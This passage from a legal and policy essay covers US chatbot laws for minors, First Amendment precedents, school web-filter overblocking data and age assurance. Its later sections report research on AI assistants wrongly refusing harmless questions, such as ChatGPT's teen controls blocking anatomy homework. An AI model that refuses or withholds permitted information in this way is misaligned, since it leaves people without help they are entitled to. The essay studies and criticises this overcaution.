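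The ban on posing as a human character, real or fictional, is also broad. It covers a chatbot that claims to be a lonely 19-year-old, but it also seems to cover a history tutor that answers questions in the voice of Frederick Douglass.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had asked Governor Kathy Hochul to reject the bill for similar reasons. Its *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026) argued that companies couldn't tell in advance what complied, that adaptive tutoring and special-education tools would suffer, and that the limit should be 13 because a 16-year-old researching a school project needs more than a seven-year-old playing games. The letter partly quotes an earlier draft, which banned flattery only when a chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety. The Senate's text has no such qualification, so its ban on flattery is broader than the one CCIA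 criticized.

Hochul signed the law on 28 October. In Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media calls it the strongest such bill in the country. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told Levy it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

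### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with support from both parties. It would go further than either state by barring minors from AI companions. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026. By late June it was awaiting a full Senate vote, according to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026).

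K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported that the bill would also require every chatbot user to verify their age and every chatbot to disclose that it isn't human. A company could face criminal fines of up to $100,000 if its chatbot described sexually explicit content to a minor or encouraged violence. IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* adds that states could keep laws at least as protective as the federal one. Hawley called his approach "very modest" because he and his cosponsors could have gone much further. He also denied that the bill bans chatbots altogether, saying companies could still offer minors suitable products for learning and leisure.

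That depends on what counts as a companion. ITIF describes companions as chatbots designed to show empathy, ask personal questions and provide emotional support, and points out that some tutors and coaches do all three. The digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warned that the bill could force even search engines with AI features to check ages. It also objected that parents couldn't consent on a child's behalf and that an adult whom the system mistook for a minor couldn't appeal. The official text of the U.S. Congress' *GUARD Act* (2025) shows that the committee struck out original wording before sending the bill to the Senate, so criticism of the first version may not fully apply to the amended one.

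### From Ginsberg to Brown

American courts will judge these laws by six Supreme Court decisions about what a state may keep from minors. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Court upheld the conviction of a luncheonette owner who had sold a 16-year-old boy two "girlie" magazines that an adult could lawfully have bought. It reasoned that a state may define obscenity more broadly for minors than for adults. The Court applied the rational-basis standard, so the state didn't have to prove that the magazines harmed anyone. It was enough that legislators could rationally think they did. The legal category "harmful to minors" comes from this case.

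The Court limited that power in *Erznoznik v. City of Jacksonville* (1975). Jacksonville, Florida, had banned drive-in cinemas from showing any nudity on a screen visible from the street, partly to protect children who might be passing. Justice Lewis Powell noted that the ban covered a baby's buttocks and the body of a war victim. He wrote that government can't suppress speech "solely to protect the young from ideas or images" that legislators think unsuitable. The Court demanded a narrow rule and a strong reason, though it didn't use today's labels for the levels of scrutiny. After *Erznoznik*, a state could keep minors from material that was obscene for them, but not from everything to do with sex.

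In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the Court applied the most demanding standard to the internet. A federal law made it a crime to send minors "indecent" or "patently offensive" material online. Websites at the time had no practical way to tell who was a child, so the law would have pushed them to remove lawful material for everyone. Justice John Paul Stevens noted that a parent could go to prison for emailing birth-control information to a 17-year-old at college. The Court struck down the ban on indecency but left Congress free to ban obscenity.

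Congress tried again with a law that covered only commercial websites and only material harmful to minors, and it protected sites that checked ages. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the Court voted five to four to keep the law blocked. The majority applied strict scrutiny and thought that filters on family computers, a less restrictive method, would probably protect children at least as well without making adults identify themselves. A law could therefore fail because of its method even if the government was right about what to keep from minors.

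In *Brown* (2011), the case about violent video games, California relied on psychological studies linking the games to aggression. Justice Scalia replied that the studies showed correlation, not cause, and that the effects were small and much like those of cartoons. Under strict scrutiny, the state had to show a direct causal link between the games and harm. A state that wants to keep whole subjects away from teenagers who use chatbots would also have to show a direct causal link, and the lawsuits and surveys so far don't establish one.

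### Why the Court lowered the standard in Paxton

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) went the other way, by six votes to three. Texas had ordered websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. *Ashcroft* seemed to require strict scrutiny, but Justice Thomas's majority opinion applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. His argument has four steps:

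1. Under *Ginsberg*, a state may keep this material from minors.
2. The power to forbid something to minors includes the ordinary means of enforcing the ban.
3. Checking age is an ordinary means, as it is for alcohol or tobacco.
4. Adults may still see the material, so the check burdens their rights only incidentally.

Thomas distinguished the earlier cases by describing the federal laws in them as bans on speech to adults, with age checks available only as a defence in court. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought the Texas law singled out speech by its content and so had to face strict scrutiny, but she said it might have survived that test.

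States and technology companies have since disagreed about when *Paxton* allows age checks. States argue that it allows them wherever the aim is to protect children. The companies argue that it allows them only where minors have no right to the material. The companies have the better reading. If a state can't forbid a 15-year-old to read about contraception, it has no ban for an age check to enforce.

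Other laws about children online may avoid strict scrutiny if they don't single out content. Courts have disagreed about this in social media cases. In 2025, federal trial judges in Arkansas, Ohio and Georgia each blocked a law requiring parental consent for minors' accounts. All three applied strict scrutiny, partly because the laws exempted some kinds of websites based on what people discuss there. All three states appealed.

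In November 2025 the Eleventh Circuit voted two to one to let Florida enforce, while the case continued, a law that bars children under 14 from some platforms and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. The majority thought the law singled out platforms for features such as endless scrolling, not for what anyone posted, and would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. That August the Supreme Court had refused to block a similar Mississippi law. It gave no reasons, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional and that the companies hadn't shown enough need for an emergency order.

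Legislatures are therefore left to regulate how a product works instead of what it tells people. That distinction makes some sense for a social network, since endless scrolling works the same way whatever the posts are about. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, which mostly produces sentences. Eight of New York's twelve features begin with the words "generate outputs". A judge would have to read what an assistant wrote to tell whether it had flattered someone or given an opinion.

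### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

All of this assumes that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. If it doesn't, a state needs only a rational reason for most restrictions, and nearly all of these laws would stand.

The leading ruling is still *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit brought by Sewell Setzer's mother. Character.AI asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the claims, arguing that they would punish speech. She wrote that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech, because the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The case settled before she or an appeals court could go further, so whether a chatbot's output is speech remains undecided, even in Florida.

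California legislative staff defended SB 1119 in a committee analysis that draws on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies' choices about which posts to show are generally protected speech. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that opinion but questioned whether the protection should shrink when an AI system makes the choice. On that reasoning, a person who decides what to remove is speaking even if an algorithm carries out the decision, but if a company simply lets a language model decide what is hateful, nobody may have made an expressive choice.

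The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection went further than Barrett. Staff adopted the law professor Cass Sunstein's view that government may stop an AI that is "operating on its own". They also doubted that a child's right to information covers text from a machine that predicts words to keep the child engaged.

Companies have two good answers. One is that people do shape what an assistant says. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude set out at length how the models should talk, and both companies train their models accordingly. When an assistant tells a teenager it "can't help with that", the refusal results from a decision by people at the company. But the more an answer counts as OpenAI's own expression, the harder it is for OpenAI to tell a bereaved family that it isn't responsible for that answer.

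The other answer relies on the listener's rights. In *Lamont*, the Supreme Court protected an American's right to receive the *Peking Review* without asking whether its Chinese publishers had any rights under the US Constitution. The girl who reads a chatbot's answer likewise has rights under it, even though the chatbot has none. The staff analysis quotes a 2023 article in which Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson say that AI programs have no self to express. In that article, they were still inclined to protect AI output because of the rights of the people who make the programs and the people who read the results. Sunstein also accepts that restricting AI speech may violate people's rights.

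Courts will probably protect informative answers through one of these routes. An explanation of how a pill works is just as useful to a reader when software wrote it, and if software's authorship removed protection, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise the governor. The case for protection is weaker when a chatbot tells a 14-year-old that it loves her, because nobody at the company means it and it gives her no information she needs.

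### A ban on sexual role play with minors

If a state forbade companies to let an assistant take part in explicit sexual role play with users they know to be under 18, a legal challenge would be weak. *Ginsberg* allows states to keep such material from minors, and the rule would not restrict adults because it applies only to known minors. A company could argue that the cases concern magazines and films, not conversation, but a chatbot that responds to a child's sexual messages seems more troubling than a magazine. As the California staff noted, an adult who said the same things to a child would probably be breaking the law.

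A court could still strike down such a rule if it were drafted too broadly. Material is obscene for minors only if it appeals to a sexual interest, is patently offensive by the standards of what is suitable for minors, and has no serious value for them. A ban on "sexual content" would go further and could cover a frank answer about consent, or a 17-year-old's questions about a scene in *The Color Purple*. In *Erznoznik*, the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that was too broad in this way.

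California's separate rule against simulating romantic interest in a child is more open to legal challenge. Romance is not obscene, even for minors, and the rule could stop a chatbot from reading Romeo while a pupil rehearses Juliet's part. The state could answer that the rule requires only reasonable measures and applies to a chatbot's simulated interest in the child, not to romance in a story. A court could uphold the rule by reading it that way. Otherwise, the challenge would be moderately strong.

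Age limits are also harder to enforce if the company doesn't know which users are minors. Texas required age checks only on sites with a large share of sexual material. Very little of what people ask ChatGPT is sexual, so checking every user to stop a few conversations would be a poor fit even under intermediate scrutiny. A state would have a stronger case for requiring a check only when a user tries to start sexual role play.

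### A ban on companion chatbots for minors

A ban like the one in the GUARD Act is much easier to challenge. It would bar a 17-year-old from practising Spanish with a friendly fictional character, or talking to one about a bad day, even if every message were harmless. Its definition of a banned chatbot also depends partly on content, since it covers one that offers sympathy but may not cover one that offers only facts. If a court applies strict scrutiny, the ban will probably fail. Preventing suicides is a compelling aim, but *Brown* requires evidence that the restricted speech causes the harm, and California's time limits and crisis rules are an obvious example of a less restrictive law.

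The government's best argument is that it is banning a kind of product. It could compare the ban to Florida's law and say that simulated friendship, lasting memory and constant availability are features like endless scrolling. It could add that minors can still get the same information through ordinary assistants. If the court agreed, it would apply intermediate scrutiny, which doesn't require the least restrictive method. The argument would be more likely to succeed in the Eleventh Circuit than in most other places, and it would be stronger if researchers showed that companion chatbots harm teenagers. If chatbot output isn't speech at all, the government would almost certainly win.

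Under current law, the challengers have the stronger case, though not an overwhelming one. Their case is stronger still because parents can't lift the ban, which restricts families even more than the laws Scalia objected to in *Brown*, which require a parent's consent in advance.

Courts will probably uphold some of New York's restrictions on chatbot features and strike down others. The rules against promoting suicide or claiming to be human are the most likely to survive, because a state has strong reasons to stop a product from urging a child to kill himself, and it may forbid companies to deceive their customers. The rules against flattery and personal opinions are the most vulnerable, because they cover harmless speech and companies can't tell what they prohibit. For example, whether a chatbot tutor flatters a pupil by calling her essay excellent may depend on how good the essay is. With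 a possible penalty of $25,000 for each mistake, companies will make their tutors colder than New York intends.

Challengers may still find it hard to get the whole statute struck down, as the publishers did in their case against Iowa's library law. The legislature also provided that if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force.

### Age checks for every assistant

A law could also require everyone to prove their age before using any AI assistant, whatever they want to ask. This is the easiest of the three to challenge, because it burdens adults directly and restricts access to material that is nearly all lawful for minors too. A woman who wants to ask about leaving a violent husband would first have to show identification or have her face scanned. Some people in her position won't do that, and deterring them does nothing to further the law's purpose.

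*Paxton* is of little help here because a general assistant isn't a pornographic website. A closer precedent is a trial court ruling from December 2025, in which Judge Robert Pitman temporarily blocked a Texas law that required app stores to verify every customer's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloaded anything. He compared the law to making every bookshop check each customer's age at the door. The comparison fits an assistant at least as well as an app store, since the assistant itself supplies the reading material. Texas appealed the ruling.

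Whether governments may require age limits depends much on how the age check works and what follows from it. Under California's SB 1119, adults never have to show a company their passports, because the company either receives an age band from the user's device or applies the children's settings to everyone. Those settings mostly limit time and memory, so an adult wrongly treated as a child can still ask about anything. A challenge to that arrangement would be much weaker than a challenge to universal identity checks, though an adult held to a two-hour limit would have a fair complaint. New York's law falls between the two because it allows anonymous methods but makes adults pass a check before an assistant may give them an opinion.

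## How much lawful information filters block, from school networks to AI assistants

Congress has also used funding conditions to keep material from children. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 (CIPA) requires schools and libraries that receive certain federal funds to install internet filters. The Supreme Court stopped two direct restrictions on websites in *Reno* and *Ashcroft*, but it upheld this condition on funding. American schools have therefore filtered pupils' internet access for more than twenty years, long enough for researchers to measure the filters' errors.

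A teen mode makes the same kind of decision about answers that a filter makes about web pages. The filter studies show how to measure wrongful refusals and what tends to happen when someone makes the software stricter, though not how often ChatGPT wrongly refuses a teenager.

### What CIPA requires

Most of the money comes through E-rate, a programme that gives schools and libraries discounts on internet access and network equipment. The Federal Communications Commission's guide *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA)* explains that recipients must block pictures that are obscene or child pornography. On computers that minors use, they must also block pictures that are harmful to minors. A school's laptop needs a filter even when a pupil takes it home, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *CIPA Compliance*.

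The filtering duty covers pictures, not text, so no school has to block a written explanation of how levonorgestrel works. Schools must also adopt a safety policy that addresses minors' access to "inappropriate matter", but the law lets local authorities decide what is inappropriate, and many define it broadly. A district that filters too little can lose its discount, but, as The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024) points out, the law sets no penalty for filtering too much. Lawsuits also push AI companies toward more filtering.

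Some people have also read CIPA as stricter than it is. An E-rate audit once found that a school had broken the rules by allowing access to certain social networks. The FCC then clarified that such sites are not in themselves harmful to minors (Inside Privacy's *FCC Adopts Rules Implementing the Protecting Children in the 21st Century Act*).

When staff may switch off a filter depends on which federal programme provides the funding. Under E-rate, they may disable it for an adult who is doing research or has another lawful purpose. Under a separate library grant programme, they may disable it for anyone, according to the opinion reproduced in Issues in Internet Law. A 15-year-old could therefore use an unfiltered computer in one town's library but not in the next town's. Under CIPA, people stop being minors at 17, a year earlier than under most chatbot laws.

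Unblocking a page that a filter blocked by mistake is different from disabling the filter. A librarian may unblock a page about contraception for a 15-year-old under either programme, because CIPA never required anyone to block it.

### United States v. American Library Association

Libraries, library users and website publishers challenged CIPA's rules for libraries, but not its rules for schools. A trial court struck down the library rules in 2002. The Supreme Court reversed, six to three, in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), but the six justices did not agree on a reason.

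Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four justices, treated internet access as part of a library's collection. Most libraries already kept pornography off their shelves, and judges didn't demand a special justification for that, so he saw no reason to treat online pornography differently. He also wrote that Congress could require libraries to spend its money on the purposes it had chosen. He thought easy unblocking answered the complaint about wrongly blocked pages, and he didn't accept that a user's embarrassment at having to ask made the law unconstitutional.

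Justice Anthony Kennedy's vote depended much more on unblocking. He wrote that there was little left to decide if a librarian would unblock a page or turn off the filter for an adult "without significant delay", and the government had assured the Court that libraries would do so. Justice Stephen Breyer applied a more demanding test than Rehnquist, but he thought asking a librarian was no more of a burden than requesting a book from closed stacks or another library. Kennedy and Breyer both invited adults to sue if a library didn't disable its filter promptly, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. American Library Association*. Justice David Souter, dissenting, compared filtering to cutting pages out of an encyclopedia.

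If Kennedy and Breyer had voted the other way, the government would have lost five to four. Their narrower reasoning is therefore the best guide to what the case decided, which is that Congress may require filters in libraries if adults can easily have them switched off.

That safeguard has proved weaker than it sounds. Adults in rural Washington State sued a library district that reviewed blocked sites one at a time but wouldn't turn off the filter on request. The state's supreme court ruled for the library in 2010, and a federal judge did the same in 2012.

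The 2003 decision gives minors even less. Neither Kennedy nor Breyer required a way for a 15-year-old to get a page the filter had blocked by mistake, although she may have the fewest other ways to find it.

### PFLAG v. Camdenton

A school district in Camdenton, Missouri, filtered the internet using URL Blacklist, a free list of websites whose creator worked from home in Britain under the name "Dr. Guardian". PFLAG, an organisation for the families and friends of gay people, sued the district along with three other website publishers and a pupil. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri granted them a preliminary injunction in *PFLAG v. Camdenton R-III School District* (2012).

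URL Blacklist drew on a volunteer-run web directory that had separate categories for "sexuality" and "gay, lesbian, and bisexual", the second of which included pages on history, law and religion. It put nearly all the sites from both into one "sexuality" list, which the school district blocked. It generally filed sites hostile to homosexuality under "religion", which the district did not block, but it put the site of Evangelicals Concerned, a religious group with a supportive view, in the "sexuality" list.

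Judge Nanette Laughrey found that the filter discriminated by viewpoint and that the district intended it to. Officials had kept using it after two warning letters from the ACLU, a civil-liberties group. One board member had worried about pupils reading that it was "okay to be gay". The filter was also poor at blocking sexually explicit sites. It missed about 30% of a sample of 500, while a competitor, CIPAFilter, missed 3.2%. Only 2.4% of the sites on the district filter's "sexuality" list were ones that CIPA prohibits. These figures came from CIPAFilter's developer, who had an interest in the result, but that interest does not easily explain so large a gap.

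The district's main defence was that pupils could ask it to unblock sites. Over five or six years it had received about 2,000 requests, answered them within 24 hours and granted around 80%. Laughrey held that this didn't remedy the discrimination. Libraries in the 2003 case had blocked a subject, so having to ask didn't burden one side of a debate more than the other. In Camdenton, only pupils who wanted supportive material had to ask, wait up to a day and risk being identified. The request form gave "jdoe for John Doe" as an example of a username, and the pupil who sued feared that asking would bring more taunting.

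Laughrey said she would have applied the more lenient approach of the 2003 case if the district had blocked everything about gay people, both friendly and hostile. Under the ruling, a school can therefore make its filter easier to defend by blocking more.

Camdenton settled in March 2012, agreeing to stop blocking the supportive sites, accept 18 months of monitoring and pay $125,000 in legal costs (ACLU's *PFLAG v. Camdenton R-III School District*). The court's decision doesn't bind other courts, and it relied partly on *Pico*. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Missouri, no longer treats *Pico* as a First Amendment precedent. The publishers also argued that government can't exclude speakers because of their opinions, and that part of the decision is more likely to survive.

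### The price of stricter settings

The clearest measurement of overblocking, and one of the oldest, is *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, which Richardson, Resnick and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2002. They imitated teenagers' searches, running 24 on health and six for pornography, and sorted the results by hand into 2,467 health pages, 516 pornographic pages and 1,004 others. They tested seven filters, six of them common in schools and libraries, at two or three levels of strictness.

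The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The others show how many more pages each stricter setting would block if pupils requested 1,000 pages of each kind.

| Setting | Pornography blocked | Health pages blocked | Extra pornographic pages stopped | Extra health pages lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% | – | – |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% | 30 | 36 |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% | 10 | 190 |

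The first step blocks slightly more than one additional health page for each additional pornographic page it stops, and the second blocks 19. The second figure is rough because the published percentages are rounded, so the true gain in blocked pornography could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two percentage points. Even with a two-point gain, the second step would block more than nine additional health pages for each additional pornographic page.

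The cost also depends on what pupils look for. If H and P are the numbers of health and pornographic pages they request, and h and p are the rises in the two blocking rates, then

health pages lost per pornographic page stopped = (h × H) ÷ (p × P)

With the mix of pages in the study, the first step blocks about six more health pages for each additional pornographic page it blocks, and the second blocks about 90. The ratio would be even higher at a school where pupils mostly do homework.

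The top row supports the case for filters. Filters set to block only pornography stopped nearly nine-tenths of it and very little else, with little difference between products. But few institutions seem to have used that setting. Of 20 school and library systems that the researchers polled, only one did, according to California Healthline's *Internet Filters Often Block Sexual Health Information, Study Finds*.

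Wrongful blocking was more common than average on the subjects for which teenagers most need privacy. PBS (2002) reported that, at the least restrictive setting, filters blocked about one in ten health pages found in searches for "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". At the intermediate setting, they blocked between 20% and 27%. At strict settings, filters blocked a page on herpes from the Centers for Disease Control and a birth-control guide from the Food and Drug Administration (Associated Press (2002)). A filter would have been much more likely to wrongly block the girl asking about emergency contraception than a classmate asking about diabetes.

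Software and the web have changed a great deal since 2002, so 24% is not a reliable error rate for current filters. The general pattern is more likely to hold, with filters catching obvious pornography at any setting and stricter settings mostly blocking more material that only resembles it.

### Later audits and schools' own records

Later audits are better at finding errors than at estimating how common they are. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, collected examples of errors, including an allergy guide and a fly-fishing site that a filter had labelled pornography. Another filter blocked the National Rifle Association but not gun control groups. EFF tested filters with searches taken from state curriculums and found that the software blocked even some curriculum sites.

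Internet providers in Britain filter adult content for households. Open Rights Group's *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms* used a database of more than 35 million websites and found that filters blocked over 760,000 of them. Most of those blocks may have been correct, but the group had forwarded more than 1,300 successful complaints about wrong blocks and thought these were only a fraction of the errors.

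Journalists have since obtained records from American schools under public records laws. WIRED's *Inside America's School Internet Censorship Machine* reports that a filter on take-home laptops in Albuquerque, New Mexico, blocked students' searches, including one about suicide risk. The district's logs for January 2022 to August 2023 contained more than 117 million blocks, according to WIRED.

The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, got records from 16 school districts in 11 states. The districts' filters logged over 1.9 billion blocks in about a month. In the 13 districts that supplied the categories of blocked sites, games and social media were among the most common, and pornography was not in the top ten in any of them. Eight of the 13 had blocked sites labelled "sex education" or "abortion", and nine had blocked sites in a general health category.

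A block in these totals could be a single advertisement on a page that otherwise loaded normally. The Markup's *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (2024) explains that the reporters began with the 15 districts that had banned the most books, so the sample doesn't represent the country. The logs also included visitors' browsing as well as pupils', and some of the strangest blocks, such as the Merriam-Webster dictionary and the Centers for Disease Control, came from stricter settings for guests.

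Rockwood School District, near St. Louis, blocked nearly 50 sites in a category called "human sexuality". None hosted pornographic images. Middle-school pupils couldn't open the website of the Trevor Project, which offers suicide prevention to young gay and transgender people, but they could read that of Focus on the Family, a conservative Christian group that opposes homosexuality. Rockwood's head of technology had not heard of the Camdenton case, though Camdenton is about 150 miles away.

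This is overblocking if judged by CIPA, which was never meant to withhold the Trevor Project, but not if judged by Rockwood's own policy. The district had chosen to block the whole category for younger pupils, so better software would not unblock the site. In Forsyth County, Georgia, a filter blocked videos about Picasso, including an analysis of *Guernica*. Nobody there seems to have wanted to keep Picasso from children, so a more accurate filter would help.

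A company that restricts what its AI assistant tells teenagers can make two kinds of mistake. Its model may misclassify a harmless question, or its policy may cover questions that teenagers should be able to ask.

### What students and teachers report

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights nonprofit, surveyed 1,316 students in grades 9 to 12 and 1,006 teachers of grades 6 to 12. Nearly all said their school used a filter. Among them, 68% of students said it had blocked something they needed for an assignment in the past school year, and 71% of teachers said this had happened to their students. Forty-six percent of students said it had happened to them at least three times. Nearly half of each group thought schools were more likely to block reproductive health than other subjects.

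The survey's 68% is compatible with the *JAMA* study's 1.4% error rate because the first is a share of students and the second is a share of pages. If a filter wrongly blocks 1.4% of the pages a student needs, at random, the chance of at least one wrong block in n pages is 1 − 0.986ⁿ. That chance reaches 68% at about 81 pages, or a little over two a week in a school year, so even a filter this accurate could obstruct most students at least once. The survey doesn't establish whether school filters are that accurate, because students judged for themselves what they needed.

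In the same survey, 62% of students admitted using workarounds to get past filters, and 75% of teachers said their students did. A blocked page is easy to look up on a phone with a data plan, but students without one may have to give up. This could help explain an earlier finding from the same organisation, reported by The Markup, that 62% of teachers in high-poverty schools said filters could make assignments harder to complete, compared with 50% elsewhere.

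In the same survey, 94% of parents thought schools should let them comment on what to block, but only 15% had been asked (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025, *Out of Step*). The Center for Democracy & Technology's next survey, in October 2025, focused on AI (*CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools Connected to*).

Filters can also keep pupils from using AI assistants. In 2024, 35% of teachers said their school blocked ChatGPT or similar tools. *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle With Classroom AI Policy* (Hendrix, Mills Rodrigo and Karpas, 2026) describes much broader restrictions that the two largest US districts announced on the same day in September 2026. New York City effectively banned most AI tools for pupils up to eighth grade and allowed high schools a limited set. Los Angeles suspended generative AI for a year for all its roughly 378,000 students. CIPA doesn't require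 either policy, since its filtering rule covers images and a chatbot's written answers are text.

### How a written policy becomes a refusal

A web filter mostly checks addresses against a list compiled in advance. An AI assistant generates each answer on request, so filtering its answers requires software that can evaluate new text. A company can train the assistant itself to withhold some content, add a separate classifier, or do both.

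The teen-safety policies that OpenAI wrote for outside developers use the second method, with a safety model called gpt-oss-safeguard as the classifier. They cover six areas: graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals and behaviours, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent role play, and age-restricted goods and services. The process works roughly like this:

1. The developer picks a policy and edits it to suit the product.
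2. The safety model receives the policy together with a piece of text, which may be the teenager's message or the assistant's draft reply.
3. The model reasons about whether the text falls under the policy and returns a decision.
4. The developer's own software acts on the decision. It might refuse, ask the assistant for a milder answer, add a helpline or do nothing.

Unlike a list of blocked addresses, a model that applies a written policy can take account of context, so it could in principle allow a nude by Picasso and block a pornographic photograph described in similar words. A developer who finds a mistake can also rewrite a sentence of the policy without retraining the model. But OpenAI warns that developers who struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules may end up with "overly broad filtering".

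The question about emergency contraception should not fall under any of the six areas. But until 2013, younger teenagers in the US needed a prescription for the levonorgestrel pill. A classifier trained on older text could wrongly treat it as age-restricted, and the developer might never notice.

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if forbidden requests are rare. If 100 of 10,000 messages from teenagers break the policy, a classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 90 messages correctly and 198 by mistake. More than two-thirds of the messages it flags would be allowed under the policy. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. It is worse for an assistant used mostly for homework than for a site full of pornography, because a smaller share of the assistant's requests are forbidden.

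### Tests of harmless questions

Researchers measure how often AI assistants refuse harmless requests by asking questions that sound dangerous but aren't. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) contains 250 such questions, including how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. Cui and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test, OR-Bench, and found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and neither study used a teenager's account.

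At least one team has looked for overblocking on a young person's account. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) had adults pose as children on a ChatGPT account with parental controls on. The tests covered seven areas, including physical harm, pornography, health and fraud. The team defined the overblocking rate as the share of harmless, educational questions that the system refused or strongly blocked.

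They found overblocking common near sensitive subjects. ChatGPT refused homework questions about anatomy, requests for historical analysis that quoted slurs, and requests for advice on how to avoid being hacked. The problem was worst when a question contained a word associated with a forbidden category, even if its purpose was plainly educational. Filters made much the same mistake in 2002, when they kept teenagers from health pages. The written results don't give a rate, so we can't compare them with the 1.4% or the 24%.

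On health questions, the product generally did better than OpenAI's older models, but it sometimes gave answers that the researchers considered unsuitable for a minor without a disclaimer. An assistant can therefore be too cautious and too permissive on the same subject. But another reviewer might consider a correct answer about contraception safe without a warning. A ChatGPT model was the main evaluator of the answers, and people checked part of its work.

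Some health questions also triggered an email to the linked parent. Ersoz and colleagues don't identify those questions, and some may have involved self-harm. Still, a girl's worry that asking about her health could alert her mother isn't entirely irrational. Parents got no email when ChatGPT refused harmless questions, so they had no reason to ask for a correction.

The tests have three limits as evidence about teen modes. An AI model wrote the starting questions, and real children may phrase theirs differently. The tests also predate OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Most importantly, the main results don't compare the child's account with an adult's. If ChatGPT refuses an anatomy question from everyone, the refusal is a fault, but the age policy didn't cause it.

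A better test would send the same harmless questions to matched adult and teen accounts, many times each, and have doctors and teachers mark what is missing from the answers. The difference between the two accounts would show how much information the age policy withholds. The Youth AI Safety Institute already had teen accounts and psychiatrists to review prompts, so its next assessment could include a few hundred ordinary questions about contraception, puberty and medicines. Repeating the test at several levels of strictness would show whether moving to the strictest level withholds as much additional harmless information as it did with web filters.

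### Noticing a block and appealing it

A pupil in Rockwood who tries to open a blocked page sees a message that the page doesn't comply with CIPA or the district's requirements. The message is misleading because it cites a federal law that may not apply, but she still knows that something is missing. She would also know if an AI assistant refused outright to answer her, but not if it answered and left out the 72-hour limit.

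Outsiders can also examine school filters more easily than those of AI assistants. School districts are public bodies that keep logs, and 16 of the 26 that The Markup approached handed over records. OpenAI has no duty to give reporters its records, so people who want to know what it withholds from teenagers have to send test questions and infer the rule from the replies.

Schools often make it hard to appeal a block. Only three of The Markup's 16 districts let students ask directly for a site to be unblocked, and another three accepted requests through teachers. Cameron Samuels, a student in Katy, Texas, first encountered the blocks on gay and transgender sites in ninth grade but didn't get the school board to lift them for high schools until senior year, with the ACLU's help. Even a good appeals system will miss most errors if people don't use it. In Britain, Open Rights Group had received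 only 122 requests to unblock counselling and mental health sites, perhaps because people looking for a counsellor rarely stop to file a complaint.

A teenager who gets a refusal from an assistant can appeal more quickly and informally, by explaining that she is doing biology homework. Often that should be enough, but companies have a reason to distrust the explanation, because a teenager who wants to get round a safeguard can give it too. No person reviews the decision unless the company provides for that. An adult whom OpenAI wrongly places in its teen version can verify her age and leave, much as Kennedy expected adults in libraries to have the filter switched off, but a real 15-year-old has no equivalent option.

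A successful appeal against a web filter also helps other people. When the Camdenton school district approved a site, it added the site to a list, and every later pupil could open it. But if a teenager persuades an AI assistant to answer, the next teenager who asks may still be refused. A company could help later users in a similar way by collecting the refusals that users dispute, having people review them, and adding the mistaken ones to the tests it runs before each update.

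### Partial answers

A web filter usually has to allow or block a whole page, so it may block an entire guide to puberty because of one flagged diagram. An assistant can leave out the diagram and keep the explanation, which may be its greatest advantage. Ersoz and colleagues recommend that companies prefer a safe, age-appropriate rewrite to a blanket refusal whenever a question could be educational.

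OpenAI has moved away from outright refusals for users of all ages. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training GPT-5 to consider whether an answer would be safe, not only whether the question sounds dangerous. When full detail would be risky, the model can give general information and explain what it won't provide. A student asking about explosives might learn why some compounds are unstable without getting a recipe.

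The value of a partial answer to a health question depends on what it leaves out. A test that counted only refusals would record a reply that omitted the 72-hour limit as a success.

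## Whether an assistant can tell who is a minor

A company that leaves the 72-hour limit out of its answers to teenagers will also leave it out for adults it mistakes for teenagers. If it gives only minors the extra crisis protections, minors it mistakes for adults won't get them. The harm or good done by an age-differentiated policy therefore depends partly on how often the company gets ages wrong.

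### Six methods of age assurance

| Method | What it collects | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stated age | A birth date that the user types in | Children lie |
| Identity document | A photo of a passport or licence, often with a selfie | Some adults have no document, and thieves want the images |
| Face-based estimate | A selfie or short video | The estimate is often several years out |
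| Age prediction | Account history, times of use, subjects discussed | Some adults use the product as teenagers do, and new accounts have little history |
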